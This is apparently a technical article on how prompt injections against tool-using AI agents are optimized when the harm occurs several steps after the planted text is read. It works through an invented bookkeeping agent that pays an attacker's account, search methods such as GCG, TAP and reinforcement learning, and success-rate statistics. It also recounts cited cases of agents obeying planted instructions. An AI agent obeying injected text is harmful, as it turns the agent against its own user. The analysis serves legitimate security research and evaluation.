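# Credit assignment in optimized prompt injection: attacks on AI agents whose harm appears several steps later

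## Tool-using agents, injected instructions and the delay before harm

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read strangers' text. An attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or document, and an AI agent that reads them while working for somebody else follows them. The attacker may write the text by hand, but researchers increasingly use a program that tries many versions and keeps the ones that work best. Identifying those versions is fairly easy when the agent reacts at once, but much harder when it reads the text early in a task and does the harm several steps later, after more lookups and reasoning. Published estimates of how vulnerable agents are to injection depend a good deal on how researchers get around this difficulty.

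### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a software function, such as one that searches a mailbox, opens a file or sends money. The model itself only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as an amount and an account number. The program around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes the next call, repeating this until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The earlier steps serve as short-term memory, as Willison points out, so a sentence the agent read at step 2 can still affect what it does at step 6.

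Most agents also write out some reasoning between tool calls. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced this pattern, expanded an agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so that writing down a thought counts as an action. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe the resulting cycle as thought, action and observation, where the observation is the tool's output.

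A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including all the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A rollout is one complete run that researchers carry out to see what the agent does. One rollout is weak evidence of how an agent behaves, because model outputs vary between runs. The same agent, given the same task and documents, may pay a bill correctly the first time and wrongly the second.

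### Instructions in the data

A language model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. Special markers in the sequence show where the user's request ends and a tool's result begins. Hofer and colleagues explain that no architectural barrier separates the two, so the model processes an order hidden in an email the same way as an order from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, argues that defences that teach a model to tell instructions from data try to add a distinction the underlying technology lacks. The agency thinks it may be better to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with real powers that outsiders can talk it into misusing.

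*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named the attack "indirect prompt injection" when chatbots had only just begun to search the web. The paper showed that an attacker needs no access to the victim's conversation. The attacker can place text where the system is likely to retrieve it, such as on a public page, or send it in an email that an assistant will process. Until then, most people had assumed that anyone attacking a language model would be typing into it.

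OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's automated attacker put a malicious email into a test user's inbox. Later, the user asked the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while working on this, treated the planted text as authoritative, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

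Prompt injection shares methods with jailbreaking, and people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its maker has prohibited. In a prompt injection, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a third party tries to turn the system away from what the user intends, and the user is usually the one harmed, for example through leaked private data, deleted files or messages sent in the user's name.

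Jailbreaks and injections also differ in what they must make the model do. A jailbreak has made good progress once the model starts to comply, but an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right parameters. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a model made more compliant in general will not necessarily emit that call.

### A payment to the wrong account

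An invented case will serve from here on. A small company has an agent that does its bookkeeping, and a member of staff asks it to settle the bills that are due. The run goes like this:

1. The agent lists the unpaid bills.
2. It opens a document from one of the suppliers.
3. It looks up the supplier's entry in the company's records.
4. It looks up the matching purchase order.
5. It looks up earlier payments to the same supplier.
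6. It pays the bill, into an account that belongs to the attacker.

The document at step 2 is mostly an ordinary bill, with the right goods and the right amount, but an attacker has added a passage meant to steer the payment to the attacker's account. The attacker does nothing else. The agent carries out every step from step 3 onwards, and because it would make much the same lookups with an unaltered bill, the log may show nothing odd before the payment.

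Researchers have tested similar cases. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated workplaces for testing injections on agents. Its simulated bank includes a user who asks the agent to pay a bill from a text file and an attacker who wants money sent to another account. Hofer and colleagues ran optimized attacks on a similar bill-reading task. In one successful attack, GPT-5, the strongest model in their study, wrote that the account number did not look standard and asked for confirmation, but still incorporated the attacker's payment details into the task.

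Between step 2 and step 6, the agent writes reasoning that the attacker does not control and reads records that the attacker has probably never seen. At step 5 it may notice that all the earlier payments went somewhere else. A gap of four steps is also short. The attacker's goals in AgentDojo take from one to twenty steps to carry out, and OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found injections that lead an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI says most earlier automated testing had looked for simpler failures, such as a specific string in the output or one unintended tool call.

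### Searching for the text

To optimize an injection is to treat its wording as the thing to adjust. Write x for the planted text and H for the event that the harm happens. The attacker is looking for the x that makes P(H | x) as large as possible, where the probability is taken over everything that can vary from one run to the next. No formula gives the answer, so a program searches: it proposes a text, gets a score for it, uses the score to propose others, and stops when it succeeds or when its budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues sort the automated methods into three families. (They count human testers as a fourth, and note that people often still do better than the programs.)

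*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches token by token. GCG uses the model's gradients, which indicate roughly how the score would change if a given token were different, to pick promising replacements. It then tests a batch of these and keeps the best. The method needs access to the model's weights. Its original score was the probability that a chatbot would begin its answer by agreeing to a forbidden request. GCG maximizes this probability by minimizing −log p(y* | x), where y* is the agreeing phrase and x here is the whole prompt.

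*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, or tree of attacks with pruning, which uses another language model to write the attacks. In that version, the attacking model proposes variants, and an evaluating model throws out the weak ones and scores the target's replies to the rest. The best variants go on to the next round. TAP only needs to query the target.

Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself. The model writes a text, the target agent runs, and the attacking model receives a reward. Training then changes its weights to make texts like the rewarded ones more likely. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model this way, and OpenAI trained a frontier model of its own.

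GCG and TAP both began as jailbreaking methods. Hofer and colleagues adapted them to agents and found that TAP did far better, although it uses much less information about the target. When they replaced GCG's gradient guidance with random token proposals, the results were about as good, so the gradients were contributing little. They suspect that the landscape of possible injections is too rough for such local guidance to help much.

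### What counts as success

Nearly all of this literature reports an attack success rate, the share of runs or test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The rate means little unless the reader knows how the researchers judged success. The agent's own account of the run is unreliable, because an agent may say it has sent money when the transfer failed, or send the money without mentioning it.

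AgentDojo checks the environment instead. Each of its four simulated settings (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) has a state, which is the data in its applications, such as inbox messages and account transactions. A user task is a request together with code that checks whether the agent has fulfilled it. An injection task is an attacker's goal, also with its own code. Debenedetti and colleagues pair the user tasks in each setting with the injection tasks, which gave 629 test cases in the first version; the full benchmark that Chen and colleagues ran had 949. The attack text goes into placeholders in the data, in places where an outsider could plausibly write. After the agent finishes, the code compares the state before and after the run. For the bookkeeping agent, it would check the transactions for a new payment to the attacker's account.

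Some other benchmarks use a language model to judge the run. This takes less work to set up, but Debenedetti and colleagues noted that text able to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. Code that checks a list of transactions avoids this problem, but it finds only what it was written to detect. If the injection confuses the agent so badly that it pays nobody, the attack counts as a failure even though the supplier goes unpaid. AgentDojo captures such damage by separately measuring how often the agent still completes the user's task under attack.

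Even with a good check, the measured success rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Hofer and colleagues report a success rate of 45.2 percent for the best version of TAP and 24.1 percent for the best version of GCG. Against GPT-5, the best result was an average of 4.7 percent over all runs. But the same method succeeded at least once in four independent attempts on 30 percent of the task pairs, a figure that matters more to an attacker who can send several documents. Success also depends on how many trial evaluations the attacker can run. Chen and colleagues allow up to 260 on each pair of tasks and reach 58 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the best of the handwritten attacks they compared reached 23.6 percent. Newer models have since replaced all of these targets, so the figures are better evidence about the methods than about any agent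 now on sale.

### Feedback at the wrong end

A check on the final state is the right way to decide whether an attack has worked, but it is a poor guide for a program that is still searching for one. Suppose the program tries a hundred versions of the supplier's document and none of them brings the attacker any money. The check returns the same "no" for all hundred. In ninety-nine of the runs, perhaps, the agent ignored the added passage. In the remaining run, it adopted the attacker's account at step 2, kept it through steps 3 and 4, and dropped it at step 5, when the earlier payments showed a different number. The program should build on the version used in that run, but the check's results don't identify it.

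GCG doesn't face this problem in its original setting, because its target phrase comes directly after the prompt and the phrase's probability can be computed immediately from the model's weights. Here, three lookups and the agent's own intermediate text come between the document and the payment, and all of them can change from one run to the next. OpenAI gives "sparse and delayed success signals" as a reason for choosing reinforcement learning, a field that has long worked on credit assignment, the problem of determining which earlier choice deserves credit for a later result. But even a training method that can handle delayed rewards needs a source for them. The search needs feedback on the text that the agent reads at step 2, and the outcome is known only at step 6.

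## The credit assignment problem for an attacker who acts once

Minsky (1961) described a version of this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, for programs that play chess or checkers. A game has a clear result, but a program makes a vast number of internal decisions before reaching it, and Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" If the credit for a win were split equally among a million decisions, each would get a millionth. Minsky thought this could work only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, which restricts the machine to easy problems.

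Minsky's example of failure was Friedberg's system, which was meant to learn to write tiny programs for a simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random and ran them. After a success, it made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment. He argued that a program works because groups of instructions act together, so the system learns little when single instructions are rewarded.

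Minsky concluded that for hard problems, designers would have to define success "in some rich local sense", so that the learner gets feedback before the end. *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1984) studied a system that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The only signal it received about its performance was that the pole had fallen or the cart had run out of track. One component chose the movements, while another learned from the failures to judge the situation at each moment. The first component could then learn from these judgments between failures. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) developed the idea into a general method, which corrects each prediction towards the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome.

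The modern definition is broader. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) starts from a function K(c, a, g), which takes a context c (such as the current state), an action a and a goal g, and returns the action's influence on reaching that goal. The credit assignment problem is to approximate K from a finite record of experience. The definition doesn't specify how to measure influence. One could use the average result after the action, or the action's causal effect, which is more reliable but much harder to learn from data.

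Credit in this sense differs from correctness. Pignatelli and colleagues give the example of a task in which the first move alone settles the result. Every later move is optimal, because none can change the result, but none deserves credit. Similarly, the bookkeeping agent was going to pay the bill anyway, so the attacker is responsible only for the account number, not for the payment itself. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack goal action deflection in *MetaPI*, a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. In their other category, action injection, the agent has to do something extra, such as sending somebody a password.

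### Delay and three other difficulties

Delay usually comes with three other difficulties that call for different remedies, though people often say late harm is hard to optimize for because of the delay itself.

Delay is the number of steps between an action and its outcome, and Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In the first, the early action works only if the right actions follow, just as a key is useless until somebody carries it to the door. In the second, the result is already settled but takes time to appear. The attack on the bookkeeping agent takes the first form, because adopting the attacker's account early achieves nothing unless the agent still retains it at step 6.

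A sparse reward is zero on almost every attempt. Pignatelli and colleagues write that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, though either can occur alone. An injection that works in half of all runs, but takes effect four steps after the agent reads it, has a delayed reward that is not sparse. One that takes effect immediately, but works in only one run in ten thousand, has a sparse reward with no delay.

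Randomness means that a single success may be luck. Only repeated runs can tell, at a cost that grows quickly.

Weak influence means that the outcome hardly depends on the action. If the company's bank accepts payments only to accounts already on file, no wording will get the money out, and more runs will only make the estimated success rate of zero more precise. Pignatelli and colleagues class random transitions and rare goals as two causes of weak influence, which they measure by how much knowing the action changes the predicted distribution of final results. Someone judging an attack is better off keeping the causes separate, because more runs help with randomness but not with a bank that refuses the transfer.

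If every version of the document fails, the attacker also has a problem that comes before credit assignment, because the record contains no success to assign credit for. Pignatelli and colleagues count finding the first successes as exploration, and credit assignment begins with whatever exploration has found. They say it is an open question how many successes a method needs before it can start to learn.

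### What the attacker is trying to maximize

Let a_t be everything the agent writes at step t, including its reasoning, the name of the tool and the arguments, and let o_t be the result the tool returns. A trajectory is then τ = (a_1, o_1, …, a_T, o_T), where T is the last step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) use much the same notation in *AgentDrift*, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs with a label on every step. They locate the attack surface in the tool results o_t, because the agent did not write them but uses them to choose its next action.

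Let R(τ) be 1 if the harm happens in trajectory τ and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker's true objective is the expected harm over all the trajectories that a planted text x might produce:

J(x) = E[R(τ)] = Σ_τ P(τ | x) · R(τ)

This is the probability P(H | x) again, written as a sum over runs. (Where some harms are worse than others, R could be the amount stolen.) The probability of a trajectory splits into two kinds of factor:

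P(τ | x) = ∏_t π(a_t | h_{t−1}) · q(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_t)

Here h_{t−1} is everything in the conversation before step t, π is the agent's probability of writing a_t, and q is the environment's probability of returning o_t. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same division for ordinary learners, where the learner controls π and the environment's behaviour is unknown.

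In the bookkeeping run, x enters as part of o_2, the document the agent opens at step 2, so the agent's first two actions cannot depend on it. But o_2 stays in the conversation, so h_2, h_3, h_4 and h_5 all contain x, which can influence every action from a_3 to a_6. The company's database returns the same purchase order for the same query, whatever the supplier's document contained. So x can affect later tool results only by changing what the agent asks for, unless the agent opens the document again.

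The text thus has to affect the payment through four of the agent's choices in a row, and its effects on those choices can conflict. A wording that makes the agent more likely to note the new account at step 3 may also make it more suspicious when it sees the old account at step 5. J measures only the net effect on the payment.

### One choice, made before the run

The attacker chooses x once, whereas a chess program chooses again at every move and can recover from a bad one. Wang and colleagues assume a "passive" attacker, who places the text before the run and doesn't interact with the agent during it. *CoDeL* (2026), a method for training agents to resist injections, assumes an attacker who can write into one tool result but cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the model. *CoDeL* defines attack latency as the interval between the round with the injection and the first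 round in which the agent deviates from its task.

For the attacker, the agent is part of the environment, so the attacker's problem is a bandit, the reinforcement learning term for a task with one decision and one payoff. Strictly speaking, a bandit has no temporal credit assignment, because the attacker makes no other decision that could explain the payoff. If document A leads to theft more often than document B over enough otherwise identical runs, the difference is due to the documents, whether the theft comes one step later or fifty. Delay hurts the attacker indirectly, because each further step adds randomness and gives the agent another chance to stop relying on the attacker's claims. This tends to make successes rarer and weaken the influence of the wording.

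The formulation Chen and colleagues use for their attack generator shows the same thing. The decisions in their problem are the successive tokens of the injected text. The state is the attacker's goal, the user's task and the tokens so far, and each action appends one more token. When the text is complete, the target agent runs from beginning to end, and its whole run, whether six steps or sixty, is represented only by the reward for that text.

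Unlike an attacker who acts once, one who could answer the agent's emails while it worked would have several decisions to make and so would face a temporal credit assignment problem.

### Credit for words and credit for steps

Two attribution problems remain, and both are called credit assignment. One is to determine which sentence of the injected text changed the outcome. The other is to determine at which step of the agent's run the theft became likely.

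Chen and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that generates a group of attempts and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so they do not try to separate the effects of individual words. If the success check is the only reward and the whole group fails, every score is zero, which is why they add a second reward for apparent progress.

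Deleting one sentence, running the agent again and comparing the results could give a finer attribution. But sentences can depend on one another, as Friedberg's instructions do, and deleting them one at a time then gives misleading results. The Shapley value, from game theory, accounts for this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could have been added. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, points out that an exact calculation for n parts needs 2^n combinations. Ten sentences would therefore need 1,024 versions of the document, each run many times.

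To soundly compare an agent's action at one step of a run with an alternative, Zhang says, a researcher must restore the situation exactly as it was before that step. The agent then takes its actual action in one branch and the alternative in the other, and the researcher completes both under the same conditions and compares the average results. Zhang proves with a small example that logs alone can be worthless for this comparison. An unrecorded coin toss decides which of two actions an agent takes, the first after heads and the second after tails, and every recorded run succeeds. It may be that the first action always succeeds and the second would have failed after heads, or that the second always succeeds and the first would have failed after tails. Both possibilities produce the same log, so a researcher can't tell from the log which action is better.

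People and programs still try to assign credit from logs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite an earlier study of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, in which the best automated method found the decisive step 14.2 percent of the time. A gap between injection and action also makes an attack harder to notice. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's own synthetic runs, a simple classifier using surface features flagged 88.0 percent of the attacks in which the agent pursued the attacker's goal immediately and kept pursuing it, but only 23.1 percent of those in which the agent went back to normal work before acting on the injection.

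The two kinds of credit are related, and the relation has an exact form. Suppose that the attacker knew the agent's weights, and that text could vary smoothly, as numbers do. The gradient of the true objective would then be:

∇J(x) = E[ Σ_{t≥3} A_t · ∇_x log π(a_t | h_{t−1}) ]

This is the standard policy-gradient formula with the planted text x in place of the agent's weights. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the standard version, for training an agent. The tool factors q drop out because the tools don't respond to x directly.

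The advantage, A_t, is the credit for step t, defined as the chance of eventual harm after action a_t minus the chance just before it. If writing down the attacker's account number at step 3 raises the chance of theft from 10 to 40 percent, A_3 is 0.3. The second factor is how a small change in the text would change the agent's probability of taking that step. The attacker needs the product of the two, because knowing that the plan usually fails at step 5 does not identify which words to change. Knowing which words make the agent repeat the account number at step 3 is also of little use if the repetition doesn't affect the payment.

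### Where the gradient stops

GCG, the token-by-token search, gets its gradient by avoiding the run altogether. Its score is the log-probability of a fixed target text y*:

log p(y* | x) = Σ_j log p(y*_j | x, y*_1, …, y*_{j−1})

Everything on the right is known in advance, since the earlier tokens of the target are filled in. The model can therefore process x and y* together in one pass, without generating anything. The result is a smooth function of the numbers that represent x inside the model, so we can compute its gradient with respect to them.

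In a real run, the agent draws its words at random from the probabilities the model computes. Suppose that at step 6 the model gives the attacker's account a probability of 30 percent and the usual account 70 percent, and the agent draws the usual one. A slight change to x might raise the 30 percent to 31. For almost every possible draw, the agent will write the same account number as before, and for a few it will write the other. As x changes, the output stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero or undefined. Tools add more jumps, because a database returns one record for one account number and a different record for another, with nothing in between to differentiate.

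The policy-gradient formula differentiates the log-probability of the sampled words, which avoids differentiating the words themselves, and weights the result by how the run turned out. Liu and colleagues give the simplest version, in which the final reward R(τ) multiplies the gradient for every step, and note that its estimates vary a great deal from sample to sample. When R is zero in all the sampled runs, the estimate is also zero, so it can't guide the attacker until a run succeeds. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to the weights of their own attacking model, so they need no access to the target's weights, but they still depend on the rewards that the target's runs produce.

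### Why recorded runs go stale

One shortcut is to take a run that ended in the theft, hold that run fixed, and search for a text that makes the agent's recorded actions more likely. Because all the words are fixed, as in GCG, the gradient is available from the first action to the last.

J adds up the probability of every harmful run, but the shortcut raises the probability of only the recorded one. Any particular run of several hundred words is extremely improbable, even when theft is common. A better injection might lead the agent to phrase its notes differently or look things up in another order, which would make the recorded run less likely even though theft became more likely.

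The recorded transcript also depends on the original document, x_0, because the agent wrote its step 3 notes in response to it. If a new text x_1 replaces x_0, the notes were written in response to a passage that is no longer there. The model may still give the final payment a high probability in this edited transcript, but the agent might never have produced that transcript on its own.

Statisticians have a correction for this, called importance weighting. Each old run counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it is under the new text:

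w = P(τ | x_1) / P(τ | x_0) = ∏_{t≥3} π(a_t | h_{t−1} with x_1) / π(a_t | h_{t−1} with x_0)

The tool factors cancel, and the average of w · R over the old runs is in principle an unbiased estimate of J(x_1), as long as x_0 could have produced every harmful run that x_1 can. But w has a factor for every token the agent wrote. If the new text made each of 400 tokens 2 percent less likely, w would be 0.98^400, or about 0.0003. Most runs then have weights near zero and a few with large weights dominate the average, so the attacker has to run the agent again after any substantial rewording.

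Estimates of credit go out of date in the same way. Pignatelli and colleagues remark that picking up a key is worth nothing to a policy that never later opens the door. If a new wording gets the agent past the old payment records at step 5, adopting the account at step 3 becomes more valuable to the attacker, and an estimate from earlier runs is wrong even though step 3 looks the same.

Replaying a run from the middle is also harder than it sounds. Zhang distinguishes feeding the transcript back into the model, resuming the model from its exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. Feeding the transcript back doesn't guarantee the same internal state, and neither of the first two reverses a payment the agent has already made.

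### Step-level credit in agent training

Developers who train agents face the ordinary credit assignment problem, since the agent they are training makes all the decisions. GRPO gives every step of a run the same credit. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how training then reinforces pointless actions in runs that happened to succeed and discourages useful ones in runs that failed. Many of the methods published in 2026 try to divide the credit more finely. Their usual test beds are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

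*Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by comparing each step with steps from other runs of the same task at which the agent saw the same observation, giving more weight to those with a similar history. It also adds credit for progress over the next two steps. The best agents trained this way complete 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4 percent of WebShop tasks. Training took eight runs of each of 16 tasks in each of 150 rounds, or 19,200 runs.

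Tan and colleagues instead assign credit in hindsight. They tell the model how a successful run ended and measure how probable each action is given that ending. An action that scores above the average for its run gets extra credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6 percent to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld, and from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on WebShop. Zhang objects that such scores reflect the model's own estimate of what mattered, and that knowing the ending does not separate a useful action from a lucky one. The scores can still improve training, but this objection weakens any claim that they identify causes.

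Huo and colleagues assign credit using the environment's immediate replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts against an action, and a message that the agent has picked something up counts in its favour. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole run with credit for the step, in proportions that depend on how unlikely the agent's own response was.

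| Method | Where the step's credit comes from | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Other runs with the same observation | Many runs of one task, their transcripts and rewards |
| Tan and colleagues | Probability of the action, given a successful ending | Token probabilities, transcripts, successful runs |
| Huo and colleagues | The environment's immediate replies | Every reply, and a list of good and bad ones |
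| *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* | A mixture of run-level and step-level comparisons | Token probabilities and grouped runs |
| Restored-state comparison, as Zhang defines it | Two continuations from the same point | Control over the state of both agent and environment |

An outside attacker has very little of this. An attacker who sends a company a doctored bill may see money arrive or may see nothing. The agent's notes and lookups stay inside the company, and the company will not process the same bill eight times so that the attacker can compare results. Chen and colleagues' method only needs to query the target agent and find out whether the injected action took place. Wang and colleagues let the attacker know the agent, its defences, the underlying model and sometimes the user's task, because they want a demanding test. A company testing its own agent in a simulation can have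 everything in the table.

Even with full access, some of these methods would suit the attacker's purpose poorly. In the bookkeeping run, every lookup returns an ordinary record whether or not the agent has adopted the attacker's account, so the method of Huo and colleagues could not distinguish the two cases. Matching by observation would pair step 5 of one run with step 5 of another because the payment records are identical, even though the attacker wants to compare the planted texts earlier in the conversation, which differ.

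An outsider can also build a substitute for the target agent. Chen and colleagues study texts optimized on other models and tasks and then moved to the target. The attacker can read every transcript and restore every state of a substitute, but the resulting credit estimates describe the substitute's choices, and the real agent may be uncertain at a different step. All these training methods estimate A_t, the credit for a step, and use it to adjust the agent's weights. An attacker who cannot change the weights still has to find out which change to the document would make that step more likely.

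## Random outcomes, rare success and the cost of full runs

An attacker who acts only once per run could skip credit assignment and count how many runs end in theft for each version of the supplier's document. This takes many runs, because each run only shows whether theft occurred, and that depends on much besides the document's wording.

### Three sources of variation

The agent draws its words at random, so two runs with the same request, document and records can produce different notes at step 3. The agent is more likely to use the attacker's account number at step 6 if its notes contain that number than if they record only that the goods match the order.

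Tool results vary too. The lookup at step 5 returns a list of payments to the usual account for an old supplier, but for a new one it returns an empty list, which doesn't contradict the bill. An attacker who has tested a document against one set of records doesn't know how well it will work against another.

Users' requests also vary, and the attacker has to plant the document before knowing what they will be. The agent has a reason to pay somebody if an employee tells it to settle the bills, but not if the employee asks for a list of the bills due this month. Many requests never lead the agent to open the document.

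Let u be the user's request and e the state of the company's data. The true objective, J, is then an average over all three sources:

J(x) = Σ_u p(u) Σ_e p(e | u) · P(H | x, u, e)

The last factor is the share of runs that end in theft for a given request and state of the data, which accounts for the randomness in the agent's output. The two sums weight each request and each state by how likely it is. Suppose one request in ten is to settle the bills, and a document works in 90 percent of runs with that request but never with any other. An attacker who tests only that request will measure a 90 percent success rate, but the rate across all requests is 9 percent.

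Hofer and colleagues study both kinds of attacker. Their single-task attacker knows the exact request and the exact state of the data, so the agent's sampling is almost the only randomness left to average over. Their task-universal attacker doesn't know the request, so it optimizes one text over a set of representative tasks, hoping it will work on others. Both attackers are plausible, but the single-task success rate applies only to an attacker who knows what the agent is about to do.

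Repeating one task many times is a poor substitute for testing many tasks. If a tester picks k tasks at random and runs each m times, the variance of the estimated success rate is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(k·m)

where σ_b² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term. Take a text that works half the time on a fifth of all tasks and never on the rest, so that its true average is 10 percent. With a budget of 60 runs, trying 60 tasks once each gives a typical error of 3.9 percentage points. Trying ten tasks six times each gives 7.0.

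### The arithmetic of rare success

Suppose an attack succeeds only if the agent takes eight steps as the attacker intends, and each step has a 90 percent chance of going as intended if the earlier ones did. The attack then has a 43 percent chance of success (0.9^8). Raising that to 90 percent would require a 98.7 percent chance at each step.

The multiplication is exact because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account, but the assumption that all eight steps are equally hard is unrealistic. An agent that has copied the account number into its notes may carry it through the next five steps almost automatically, in which case those steps barely lower the attack's success rate. If one step is difficult and the other seven are easy, the overall success rate is close to that of the difficult step.

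When success is rare, the attacker may need many runs to see even one. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1 percent, the attacker needs 299 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. For small p, this number is about 3/p, so a success rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 runs.

If theft is the only reward, Chen and colleagues' method gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. At a 1 percent success rate, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

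The same formula helps in judging claims that an agent is safe. An attack that works 39 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing six times in a row. Six failures are therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, even against the one text tested.

Comparing two texts is more expensive than finding a first success. A standard formula for the number of runs each text needs is

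n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first factor reflects a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference between equally effective texts and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 10 and 15 percent, n is roughly 680. For 1 and 1.5 percent, where the better text has the same relative advantage, it is about 7,700. Attackers whose texts rarely succeed have the greatest need to find small improvements, but they also need the most runs to detect each one.

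A search doesn't need that much certainty in every comparison. It can drop obvious failures early and tolerate some wrong choices, as long as it picks the better text more often than the worse one. But very small samples are hardly better than guessing. If the attacker runs the texts with 10 and 15 percent success rates six times each, the better one has more successes only 41 percent of the time. They tie 36 percent of the time, and the worse one wins the remaining 23 percent.

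Small samples also make the best-scoring text look more effective than it is. Suppose a program tries a hundred texts, each with a true success rate of 10 percent, and runs each one six times. There is about an 80 percent chance that at least one text will succeed in three or more of its six runs, and so appear to work at least half the time. That text will probably do far worse in its next six runs. A reported success rate should therefore come from new runs done after the search has chosen a text.

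### Eighty task pairs, four searches, six tests

Hofer and colleagues separated the search for injections from the testing of them. In each of AgentDojo's four simulated settings, they paired each of five user tasks with each of four injection tasks, for 80 pairs in total. For the single-task attacks, they ran four independent searches on each pair, with different random seeds, and tested each resulting injection six times on the target agent. That makes 24 test runs per pair, and 1,920 for each combination of method and model.

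They searched for universal attacks on a separate training set of 18 pairs from three of the settings, leaving out the travel agency, and tested the results on the same 80 pairs. GPT-5 wrote the attacks for TAP, the method in which a language model proposes new texts. GCG, the token-by-token method, requires access to a model's weights, so the only GCG texts they could try against GPT-5 were ones found on small open models.

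| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 | Hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | under 1% (transferred) | 1.5 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (transferred) | 21.9 |

The 1,920 test runs give less information than 1,920 independent runs would, because runs of the same pair tend to have similar outcomes. If all the runs were independent, the margin of error on a rate near 45 percent would be about 2 points. If all 24 runs of a pair always agreed, it would be about 11 points. TAP's lead of about 21 points over GCG on Qwen3-4B is too large to attribute to chance even under the second assumption. The differences between the single-task and universal versions of each method are far too small to distinguish from chance.

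The universal texts did as well as the tailored ones, which is surprising because the program that wrote them had less information. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over several tasks at once may help a program get past dead ends that stop a single-task search. The universal approach was also faster. Four universal TAP searches produced texts for all 80 pairs in under ten hours, while the single-task approach needed 320 searches and about 190 hours.

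On GPT-5, the two versions of TAP had nearly the same average success rate, but the tailored texts succeeded at least once on about 14 percent of the pairs and the universal ones on 30 percent. If every pair had been equally vulnerable, with a 4.7 percent chance of success per run, about two thirds of them would have shown at least one success in 24 runs. Even the universal attack's successes were therefore concentrated in a minority of pairs, and 4.7 percent overstates the risk for most of the others.

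Success also depended heavily on the setting. On Qwen3-4B, stating the attacker's goal as an order, with no optimization, worked about 25 percent of the time in the Slack setting and about 20 percent in the bank, but almost never in the office workspace or the travel agency. Single-task TAP reached about 67 percent in Slack. The search for universal TAP texts never included the travel agency. When tested there, the texts lost little of their success against Qwen3-4B but dropped to zero against GPT-5, so an estimate of J from the three training settings would have been badly wrong for GPT-5 in the fourth.

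### Gradients against random guesses

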